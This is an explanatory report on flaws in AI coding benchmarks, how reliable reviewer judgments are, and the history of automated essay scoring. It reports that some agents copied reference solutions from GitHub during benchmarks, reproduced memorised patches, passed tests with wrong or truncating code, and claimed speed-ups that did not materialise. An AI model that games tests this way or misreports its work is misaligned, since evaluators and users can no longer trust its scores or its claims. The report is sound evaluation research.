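OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the count excludes any faults the filter missed.

Besides overly strict tests and underspecified descriptions, OpenAI found misleading descriptions and low-coverage tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description from OpenLibrary. The task called for a single space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Low-coverage tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

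In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) introduced a revised benchmark, with 480 of the original 731 tasks (66%) repaired or removed. Of these, 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, had faults in their descriptions or tests. The 66% seems far higher than OpenAI's figure, but it also includes 247 tasks with faults in the grading scripts or the computing environment and 21 with miscellaneous changes.

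The engineers usually repaired an unfair task by adding the missing requirement to its description rather than loosening the tests. In one task from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses, the hidden test required an application to appear as `Sample`, but the instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`. No system had passed, because none could have known to remove the ending. Once the description said to remove it, all five systems tested solved the task.

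Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the revised set. This suggests that faulty tasks caused many of the earlier failures, although the added details also make some tasks easier.

### How can a model pass a broken task?

The best score on the original SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 75 broken ones. The minimum is 105 using the engineers' count of broken tasks and 56 using the agents' count.

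Some of these passes can be explained by low-coverage tests, which make a task too easy. But the engineers chose low coverage as the main fault on only about 69 tasks. Even if a model passed all of those, it would still have passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault.

A model can also happen to make the choice that an overly strict test requires, for instance by following the conventions of the surrounding code. During validation, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks whose tests required an exact error message, a fixed order or some other detail missing from the issue. Nearly all the top submissions still passed them.

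Some agents looked up the answers. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit history. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, about a third fewer.

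Blocking the internet does not remove solutions that a model saw during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. To look for memorised solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. Given a short piece of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the golden patch (the reference solution) exactly. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another task's patch from the task ID.

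Such recall shows that a model has seen a solution, but not that it used the solution when taking the benchmark. The 31 unlikely passes are better evidence of such use. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model produced a complete golden patch. For that benchmark, there is stronger evidence that agents copied solutions during the test than that they remembered them.

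Unfair tests can also reward memorization. When strong models solve nearly all the sound tasks, the differences between their scores come largely from the unfair ones. A model that has memorized an arbitrary function name required by a test can then outscore a model that programs better but has never seen the name.

### Incorrect code that passes

The simplest way to find wrong patches is to run the project's other tests, which SWE-bench leaves out. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the available test files on 877 patches from three coding tools, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified. They ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions and reran tests to exclude unreliable ones. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the golden patch passed. Removing these patches lowers the tools' scores by 4.5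 points on average.

A full test suite can miss errors too, so Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests that would reveal differences in behavior between each AI patch and the golden patch. It succeeded for 260 of the passing patches (29.6%). One of these was for a SymPy function that wrongly rejected coordinates as imaginary when automatic evaluation was off. The golden patch corrected the faulty check. The AI patch skipped the check in that mode, which stopped the false rejections but also let through imaginary coordinates.

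Different behaviour is not always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify what the code should do. In one such case, the issue was only a request to stop Matplotlib from crashing when a user saved a figure for later use. After the AI patch, a reloaded figure had no canvas, the object it draws on, whereas the golden patch kept the canvas available.

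If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Adding the 23 that only the full test suites caught gives 97, or 11% of all passing patches. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. Much of the uncertainty about false accepts therefore comes from unclear issues, which more testing cannot settle.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests. When an AI patch and the golden patch gave different results, two of the researchers examined the case. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. One task required a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a charting library, to handle missing data. The original test used data with gaps in both x and y. One patch removed the gaps from x and y separately. It passed that test but failed when only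 x had a gap, because the two lists then had different lengths.

The researchers also found that the program for reading SWE-bench's test logs misread test names that ran over two lines. After correcting both problems, they counted 169 wrong passes, and 11 of 45 submissions changed rank.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found far more. A language model wrote tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, along with tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 submissions. The first-ranked submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

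Some of these rejections may be unfair. One issue asked Django to change how it passes a password to the database program PostgreSQL. The added test supplied a password that was not text, such as a number, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert it to text. The golden patch converts it, but the issue as summarised in the paper does not mention such passwords. The researchers tried to remove tests that only copied details of the golden patch, but this is hard to do reliably when the issue leaves those details open.

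### Tests written for each patch

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, tried to avoid this problem by tying every new test to the task description. They also wrote tests for individual patches, since different agents make different mistakes. TestJack works as follows:

1. An agent running GPT-5.5 splits the description into separate requirements and notes which ones the existing tests cover.
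2. It examines the patch for missed requirements and for tricks such as hard-coded answers.
3. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that the golden patch passes and the AI patch fails.
4. A second agent compares the test with the description and discards it if it demands something that the description does not require.

A patch counts as wrong if it fails at least one test that remains after the final step. The researchers checked 4,487 passing patches from five benchmarks and rejected 1,545.

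| Benchmark | Passing patches | Share rejected | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| All five benchmarks | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

DeepSWE supplied nearly two-thirds of the patches, so it largely determines the overall rate. It uses tasks and tests written from scratch, partly to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. One of its tests checked only that one piece of compressed data was shorter than another. A patch passed by cutting off the end of the data, which made it impossible to decompress.

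The weak point in this method is the final step, in which a language model judges what the task description requires. Yao and colleagues also tried a shorter version that reused tests from one patch on others for the same task without repeating that judgement. It rejected many more patches, but the full procedure confirmed only 49% of those rejections. They attribute the difference mainly to unclear task descriptions.

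They also ran the SWE-ABS method on DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, where the full procedure confirmed about half of the method's rejections. If the same were true on SWE-bench Verified, the SWE-ABS estimate of 20% would fall to about 10%, close to the 7.6% from TestJack and the 11% from Wang and colleagues.

These errors offset some of the false rejects. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the scores of the top 30 submissions by an average of 14.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise scores by a median of 9 points. The two groups may not have studied the same 30 submissions, and both figures are probably too high. Still, a score corrected for both errors might be only a few points from the published one, even though the tests misjudged many patches.

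### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated names and other details the tests require
- what the benchmark's operators did to keep solutions from leaking
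- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner.

The rule would also cover companies' private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE but did not disclose how it had built or checked the tasks.

Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate a model's score without the broken tasks. Aggarwal and Hu used similar data, the developers' ratings from the 2024 screening, to measure how often their judges were wrong. A thorough audit doesn't have to take a huge amount of work, either. The 23 engineers who reviewed the flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks for Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours in total.

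If operators publish the exact details that hidden tests require, as proposed, later models may learn them in training, which could undermine the benchmark. Publishing only which tasks are broken, and in what way, would avoid most of that risk and still allow others to correct the scores.

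## How far can expert acceptance be trusted as the standard?

Calling a test result a false accept or a false reject assumes that the expert is right. That assumption is much safer when several reviewers have studied a patch closely, without knowing who wrote it, than when all we know is that somebody merged it. But even careful experts often disagree. Reviewers on live projects also respond to who submitted the work, and they seldom check whether it does what its description claims.

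### Experts disagree with each other

The classic demonstration of how much readers disagree is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), in which 53 readers graded the same 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement on how the papers compare.

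The researchers wanted to find out why readers differ, so they gave them no common standard. More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from individual readers' preferences. The rest reflected a substantial core of agreement about merit and five "schools of thought" that valued different things. The readers could recognise good writing, but one reader's grade did not reliably predict the others' grades.

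Code reviewers can disagree just as badly. In *VeeReview* (2026), a study of whether changes to code come with matching checks, people labelled 25 pull requests so that the researchers could test an automated instrument against their labels. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.154 overall and no higher than 0.184 for any two raters, although the researchers had set 0.61 as the minimum for a usable reference. The instrument also agreed poorly with the raters, but with labels this inconsistent nobody could tell how much of that was the instrument's fault.

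Raters agree more when the question is narrower. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether each of 150 automated checks correctly expressed a project's rule for contributors. They agreed on 141 (94%), with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa is lower because both raters accepted most of the checks, so they would have agreed about 79% of the time by chance.

Deciding whether to merge is closer to the broad kind of question, because the maintainer has to weigh correctness, clarity, documentation and future upkeep, and two competent people can weigh them differently.

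### How disagreement limits a grader's score

If experts are inconsistent, no grader can match them perfectly. Psychologists have had a formula for this limit since Charles Spearman's work in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of grader × reliability of expert)

Reliability here is the correlation between two independent sets of scores for the same work, such as those from two interchangeable readers. The true correlation is the one we would observe between the grader's and the expert's scores if neither made random errors.

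Take an imaginary essay grader that measures exactly the merit on which readers agree, and always gives the same essay the same score. Its true correlation with the readers is 1, and so is its reliability. With 0.31 as the reliability of a single reader, the observed correlation is

1 × √(1 × 0.31) ≈ 0.56

A flawless grader would therefore correlate with one reader at only 0.56, which looks mediocre but is higher than the 0.31 correlation between two readers. These correlations alone don't show that the grader is bad, or that it judges essays better than a human expert does.

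Averaging several readers raises the limit, because their random errors partly cancel out. The average of k readers has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is a single reader's reliability. For ten readers this gives 0.82, and the flawless grader's correlation with their average rises to about 0.90. Readers trained together on a shared scoring guide also agree much more than the 1961 readers did.

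The formula does not apply directly to accept-or-reject decisions, but the same problem arises. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so a grader that rightly passed all of them would have disagreed with the maintainers on the other 32%.

High reliability would not be enough to make expert acceptance a trustworthy standard either, because the formula treats each expert's error as random and independent of the others'. If all readers favour neat handwriting, or all maintainers distrust unfamiliar contributors, they will agree more often, and their reliability will rise without their verdicts improving.

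### Do reviewers mark AI-written code down?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 people with code-review experience how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for further explanation. Each person rated eight kinds of change, once as human-written and once as AI-written, assuming that the change had passed the project's automated checks. The difference was largest for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), where 146 people rated the AI version lower, 21 rated it higher and 72 rated both the same.

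The table covers five of the eight kinds of change. The first two columns of figures show the share of respondents who were likely or very likely to accept.

| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written | Rated AI lower | Rated AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% | 16.3% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% | 8.8% |
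| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% | 9.6% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% | 4.6% |

The survey probably exaggerates the effect of authorship. The question about AI always came second, and its wording put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation. The researchers therefore treat the differences as upper bounds.

A lower rating may reflect reasonable caution rather than prejudice. Automated checks cannot prove that a refactoring preserves behaviour in every case, and a reviewer may have good reason to want more explanation when it is unclear whether anyone understands the change. About 42% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain AI-written code before they reviewed it. Projects can reasonably care about this, but it concerns the contributor rather than the patch.

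To isolate bias, researchers would have to show reviewers identical code under different names. Something close to this happened by accident in crewAI, a framework for building AI agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated text in a model's prompt. An AI-written review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved that version within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The code cannot explain the different outcomes, but a single case does not show whether people distrusted Devin's version or never read it.

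The same researchers compared 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests from five projects in the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the humans'. This gap is not strong evidence of bias against agents, because people often merged their own requests. Human-written requests that nobody else had approved were still merged 61% of the time, usually by their author, compared with 12% for agent-written requests. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the rate is slightly higher for agents, at 39% against 35%.

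Human-written pull requests also have a higher approval rate overall, at 53% against 35% for agent-written ones, but the rates vary widely between projects. In crewAI, someone other than the author approved 72% of human-written requests and 11% of agent-written ones. In Airbyte, a tool for moving data between systems, the figures were 10% and 43%. The human figure was low there because most people merged their own work without formal approval. Because approval habits differ so much between projects, the overall rates are weak evidence of how reviewers feel about AI.

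A project's past decisions on agent-written requests predicted whether it would accept a new one better than most features of the code did. Qi and colleagues studied agents' performance fixes, which aim to make software faster or less wasteful. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent-written requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the kind of inefficiency, the presence of tests and any attached measurements did not predict whether a fix was merged. However, merged fixes did delete a larger share of the lines they changed. A project's history may partly reflect how well agents work on its code, so the pattern does not prove that maintainers ignore quality.

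Bug reports pose the same difficulty. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 reports from 101 projects. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (the steps or scripts meant to trigger a bug) and 5.1% of the others. The difference could come from bias against AI or from the AI-generated reproducers being worse.

METR's blind review avoided much of this problem. If the maintainers still recognised AI-written patches and judged them more harshly for it, the measured gap between test scores and acceptance would be somewhat too large.

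### Merged code that does not do what it claims

Reviewers can also be too lenient. Performance fixes are a good test of this because anyone can check a claimed speedup by timing the old and new code. Qi and colleagues did so for 30 merged fixes written by coding agents.

They ran each version on three sizes of input, 12 times per size, and alternated between the versions so that changes in the machine's speed would affect both. A fix met their standard if it cut the median cost by a clear margin of at least 5% on the largest input. If the pull request had promised a particular speed-up, the measurement also had to be consistent with that number. The results were:

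- 18 fixes met the standard
- 3 made the code faster, but by less than promised
- 9 showed no significant gain or made it slower.

Of the ten fixes that promised a specific figure, four delivered it.

The tests that came with the fixes would rarely have exposed the failures. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they also passed on it, so passing them did not show that the fix had improved anything. Other studies of merged code cannot detect this problem if they only check whether a pull request includes tests.

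The researchers then generated tests for the changed lines and compared the old and new versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way that was missing from the description. One fix, to the Java library java-util, replaced a simple search with a binary search, which is faster on long lists but requires them to be in order, so it could miss a key if the user had inserted the keys in descending order. The project later had to fix the bug.

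These rates may be too high for agent-written fixes in general. The researchers chose fixes that changed a test and could be built and run in isolation, which favoured small changes with small benefits. Even with a random sample, 9 failures out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 49%. The researchers also had no matching sample of human-written fixes, so the result is evidence about merging, not about whether agents make more false claims than people do.

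The researchers also re-ran 23 rejected fixes and could reproduce the claimed improvement in only 6. The two samples differed in how the researchers chose them, how often they ran the code and what they counted as success, so this result doesn't show that maintainers had picked the better fixes. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of all rejections and stated no reason in 61%, so there is little sign that anyone had tested the claims.

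A second study, *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026), looked at code quality instead of speed. It examined 438 agent-written refactorings, of which projects had merged 322. It compared Pylint's warnings before and after the change for the 239 merged refactorings where this was possible. Of these, 129 (54%) introduced at least one new warning, even though refactoring is meant to improve code. Of those 129, 73 also removed old warnings.

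This is weaker evidence of careless acceptance than the failed speed-ups. The most common warnings concerned long lines and missing documentation, and a project may have its own conventions for these, or its maintainers may decide they don't matter. A maintainer might knowingly accept a long line, but not a speed-up that slows the program down. Still, METR's maintainers rejected many working patches for poor quality, and the merged refactorings suggest that maintainers of live projects often accept minor faults.

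### Why are merge rates higher on live projects?

METR's maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 23% of all attempts. Live projects accept a larger share. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports merge rates for 33,549 agent-written pull requests up to August 2025. Averaged over types of task, the rates were 45% for GitHub Copilot, 55% for Devin, 66% for Claude Code, 67% for Cursor and 83% for OpenAI's Codex.

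Part of the explanation is that people choose what to submit. A developer who runs an agent can throw away a bad patch before anyone else sees it, and the failed attempt never enters the statistics. METR's study counted every attempt. People also choose the tasks, and some are easier to get right or to review. For example, Codex's rate was 0.92 for documentation but 0.68 for performance work.

A merge rate also counts work that people have revised, whereas METR's maintainers judged first drafts. The merged version may contain a reviewer's corrections or the developer's own repairs. Earlier research by Watanabe and colleagues, cited by Qi and colleagues, found that projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but merged nearly half of those only after people had revised them.

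Selection and revision can raise the acceptance rate a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes 100 patches and a maintainer would accept 40 of them unchanged. A developer discards 40 of the bad patches, submits the other 60 and repairs 10 of the 20 bad ones among them. The project then merges 50 of the 60, a rate of 83%, although only 40% of the agent's original patches were acceptable.

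Finally, the person who submits the work may also be the one who accepts it. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests from the developer's own account. Among the merged performance fixes, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 81% of cases for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Copilot and Devin use separate bot accounts, so someone else has to merge their work.

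This difference explains only part of the ranking. On performance fixes, Cursor's acceptance rate was 42%, below Copilot's 50%, even though the person who merged a Cursor pull request was nearly always the user who had submitted it.

Most of these self-merges happened within an hour, and 97% of the fast ones had no written comments from a person. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to store the results of a calculation so that zooming would not repeat it. It checked for stored results but never recorded the information that check needed to succeed, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

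In the larger dataset, 90.6% of the pull requests have no review comments, so the merge rate mostly reflects decisions whose basis is unknown. Missing comments do not prove that nobody reviewed the code, since a project's owner may have read and tested a patch carefully before opening the pull request.

Acceptance can also depend on whether anyone pays attention to a pull request. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 68% of pull requests with only human reviewers and 45% of those with only AI reviewers. The paper attributes the difference to the value of human involvement, but the difference could equally arise because people don't bother to review changes they have no interest in merging.

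A live merge rate is a reasonable measure of how often people and agents together produce work that a project accepts, but a poor estimate of how often an independent expert would accept the agent's own work. It also cannot show that METR's blind reviewers were too strict.

### Is it better to ask whether the code survives?

Researchers could instead track what happens to the code after the merge. If other developers soon have to rewrite it, accepting it was probably a mistake. This standard does not depend on one reviewer's opinion on one day, and it can reveal faults that appear only in use, like the one in java-util.

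Studies of code survival have so far given conflicting answers. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, note that Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than lines from any agent they studied. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how soon developers changed human-written and agent-written lines, but did find that developers made more bug fixes to the agents' code.

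Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed the same 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways to find out how much such results depend on method. They varied, for example, whether to follow a line when it moves to another file, whether to count each line or each pull request once, and whether to compare code only within the same project.

Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot in this dataset, tended to last longer than human code, and this result was fairly stable. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as an independent observation, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single commit can change thousands of lines, so this method can count one decision thousands of times. When the researchers grouped lines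 by project to account for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than after shuffling the labels at random. Comparisons within the same project found no difference.

Survival is different from quality, and better statistics would not fix this more basic problem. The wavesurfer.js fix might survive for years because it does no visible harm and nobody has reason to look at it, while good code in a busy project may change within weeks because users want more from it. Sawada and colleagues, whose work the survival study reviews, found that developers most often modified AI-written files to extend their features. Survival data also exclude patches that a project rejected, so we cannot use them to estimate how many of those were good.

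Counting only later bug fixes would be closer to what we want to know, but it requires deciding which changes are bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab compared two ways of doing this with labels assigned by people. Rules based on keywords in commit messages agreed with those labels at a kappa of only 0.38, while language models reached 0.69 to 0.72, about as well as two people agreed with each other. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result about bug fixes depended on which classifier they used.

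## How did essay-scoring machines come to agree with human raters?

Essay-scoring programs agree with human raters mainly because their developers fit them to raters' scores. A program counts features such as long words, commas and grammatical errors, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the raters' scores. By the late 1990s, they often matched a human rater about as closely as a second human did. A 2012 study seemed to confirm this for nine scoring engines, but its results depend on the measure of agreement and on which human scores are used as the standard.

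### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he used "trin" for an intrinsic quality of writing that a reader cares about, such as apt choice of words. He used "prox" for a variable that a computer can measure and that approximates a trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Most researchers now call these constructs and proxies.

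In the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged the quality of 272 essays by high-school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a computer measured 30 proxes in each one. The best single predictors of the teachers' judgments were variation in word length, with a correlation of 0.53, and average word length, with 0.51. The correlation was 0.34 for the number of commas and 0.32 for essay length. Combining all 30 proxes in a weighted sum raised the correlation to 0.71.

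Weights can fit one set of essays well by chance, so Page derived them from 138 essays and used them to score 138 others. He then compared the computer with four human judges in a table titled "Which One is the Computer?". The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page concluded that, for practical purposes, nobody could tell which judge was the computer.

Critics expected the method to fail on creativity. Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight ratings per essay. After an adjustment for the number of predictors, the same 30 proxes correlated at 0.66 with the creativity ratings and 0.64 with the mechanics ratings. The teachers' ratings were less reliable for creativity (0.72) than for mechanics (0.85). Correcting for this with Spearman's formula raises the correlations to 0.78 for creativity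 (0.66 / √0.72) and 0.69 for mechanics.

Page thought the computer had difficulty with creativity because the teachers rated it inconsistently. However, the teachers' overall impression of an essay may also have influenced all five of their ratings. A program that predicted this impression would then appear to predict creativity without measuring anything specific to it. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order.

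He put the project aside because students still wrote by hand and there were no personal computers. "The world was not yet ready for it," he told Education Week (1995). By then he had revived the program, and competitors soon followed.

### How e-rater computes a score

One of these was e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used since 1999. The first version had about 60 features, from which a statistical procedure usually selected 8 to 12 for each essay topic. A feature could therefore affect the score on one topic and not on another. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with the same ten features for every topic:

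- four error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style
- organisation, which compares the essay with a five-paragraph model containing an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion
- development, which is the average length of those parts in words
- two measures of vocabulary, based on how rare and how long the words are
- two measures of topic vocabulary, which compare the essay's words with those in essays that people have already scored.

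The program gives no extra credit for a fourth main point when it scores organisation. It calculates an error rate by adding one to the number of errors, dividing by the number of words and taking the logarithm. To score topic vocabulary, it finds which of the six score levels has essays whose words are most similar to the new essay's, and also measures how similar the new essay's words are to those in essays at the highest level.

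Building and using the scoring model takes five steps:

1. Human raters score a sample of essays, typically a few hundred.
2. The program measures every feature and converts it to standard units by subtracting the sample's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Multiple regression finds the weights that minimise the squared differences between predicted and human scores. Experts can also adjust these weights or choose their own.
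4. For a new essay, the program calculates the weighted average of the standardised features.
5. It rescales the result so that machine scores have the same mean and standard deviation as one human rater's scores.

Suppose, with invented weights, that organisation counts for 50%, vocabulary for 30% and grammatical accuracy for 20%. A new essay is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for organisation, 0.5 above for vocabulary and 0.75 below for accuracy. Its weighted average is

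0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.75) = 0.60

If such averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 in the sample, the essay is 0.60 / 0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. In Attali and Burstein's data, one rater's scores had a mean of 3.67 and a standard deviation of 1.31. The essay's score is therefore 3.67 + 0.75 × 1.31 = 4.65, which rounds to 5 on the six-point scale.

The last step matters because regression predictions vary less than the scores they predict. If machine and human scores correlate at 0.7, an ordinary regression would multiply the essay's distance from the mean by 0.7. The score would then be 4.36, which rounds to 4.

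Organisation and development had the largest weights in the fitted models. The two measures of topic vocabulary together averaged 15% of the weight. Features unrelated to content made up more than 70%, even when the task was to criticise a flawed argument. A single fixed set of weights worked about as well as weights fitted to each exam.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers report several statistics when they compare a machine with a human rater:

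- Exact agreement is the share of essays to which both give the same score.
- Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by one point. Reports often add it to exact agreement.
- Correlation ignores any constant difference between the two sets of scores. A machine that scores every essay one point too low can still have a correlation of 1.
- Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa in which a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

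The formula for the last of these is

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

where Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human scores i and the machine scores j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two were unrelated, which is the human's total for i times the machine's total for j, divided by the number of essays. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

In this invented example, a machine scores 100 essays on a four-point scale but never gives a 1 or a 4.

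| Human score | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Machine: 3 | Machine: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The machine is one point off on 40 essays, so the upper sum is 40. By chance, half the essays in each row would receive a 2 and the other half would receive a 3. The four rows would then add 25, 20, 20 and 25 to the lower sum, for a total of 90. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 40/90, or 0.56.

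In another example, the machine gives each score as often as the human does. It matches the human on 56 essays and is one point off on the other 44.

| Statistic | Never gives 1 or 4 | Uses the whole scale |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 56% |
| Exact plus adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.56 | 0.66 |

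The machine that avoids extreme scores has the higher exact agreement with human raters, although it misses all of the best and worst essays. Attali and Burstein note that reducing the spread of machine scores generally raises agreement. They still matched the spread of human scores, because they thought a machine serving as a second rater should vary its scores as much as a person does.

### Early results

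In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) collected results for the four leading commercial systems. The table shows one study of each system.

| System | Test | Correlation between humans | Correlation between human and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Essay Grade | Praxis, for teachers | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| IntelliMetric | School achievement test | 0.84 | 0.78–0.85 |
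| Intelligent Essay Assessor | GMAT, for business schools | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| e-rater | GMAT | 0.82–0.89 | 0.79–0.87 |

The systems' own developers had done many of the studies in the collection. Attali and Burstein, who both worked on e-rater, found that on nine of ten sets of essays, version 2 agreed with a human rater at least as well as another human did. The exception was the set from the GMAT task of criticising an argument.

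They also warned against reading much into such results. They wrote that scoring essays by length alone could produce agreement almost as high as that between human raters, and that such a system would clearly not be valid.

### The 2012 comparison

In April 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner presented a Hewlett Foundation-funded comparison of nine companies' scoring engines. It used eight sets of student responses from six states, 22,029 responses in all. Developers could train their engines on 60% of the responses, and the engines were then tested on 4,343 others. Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones.

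The University of Akron, where Shermis was a dean, announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy". *New Scientist* quoted Jaison Morgan, a project manager, as saying the result "blew away everyone's expectations".

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, published a rebuttal in 2013. The reprint, *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), summarises the study's results. The table compares the agreement between two human raters with the median result for the nine engines. Raters scored set 2 once for ideas and style (2A) and once for grammar and spelling (2B).

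| Set | Exact agreement, humans | Exact agreement, engines | Weighted kappa, humans | Weighted kappa, engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2A | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
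| 8 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The humans lead in seven of the nine rows on exact agreement. On quadratic weighted kappa, the median engine leads in five.

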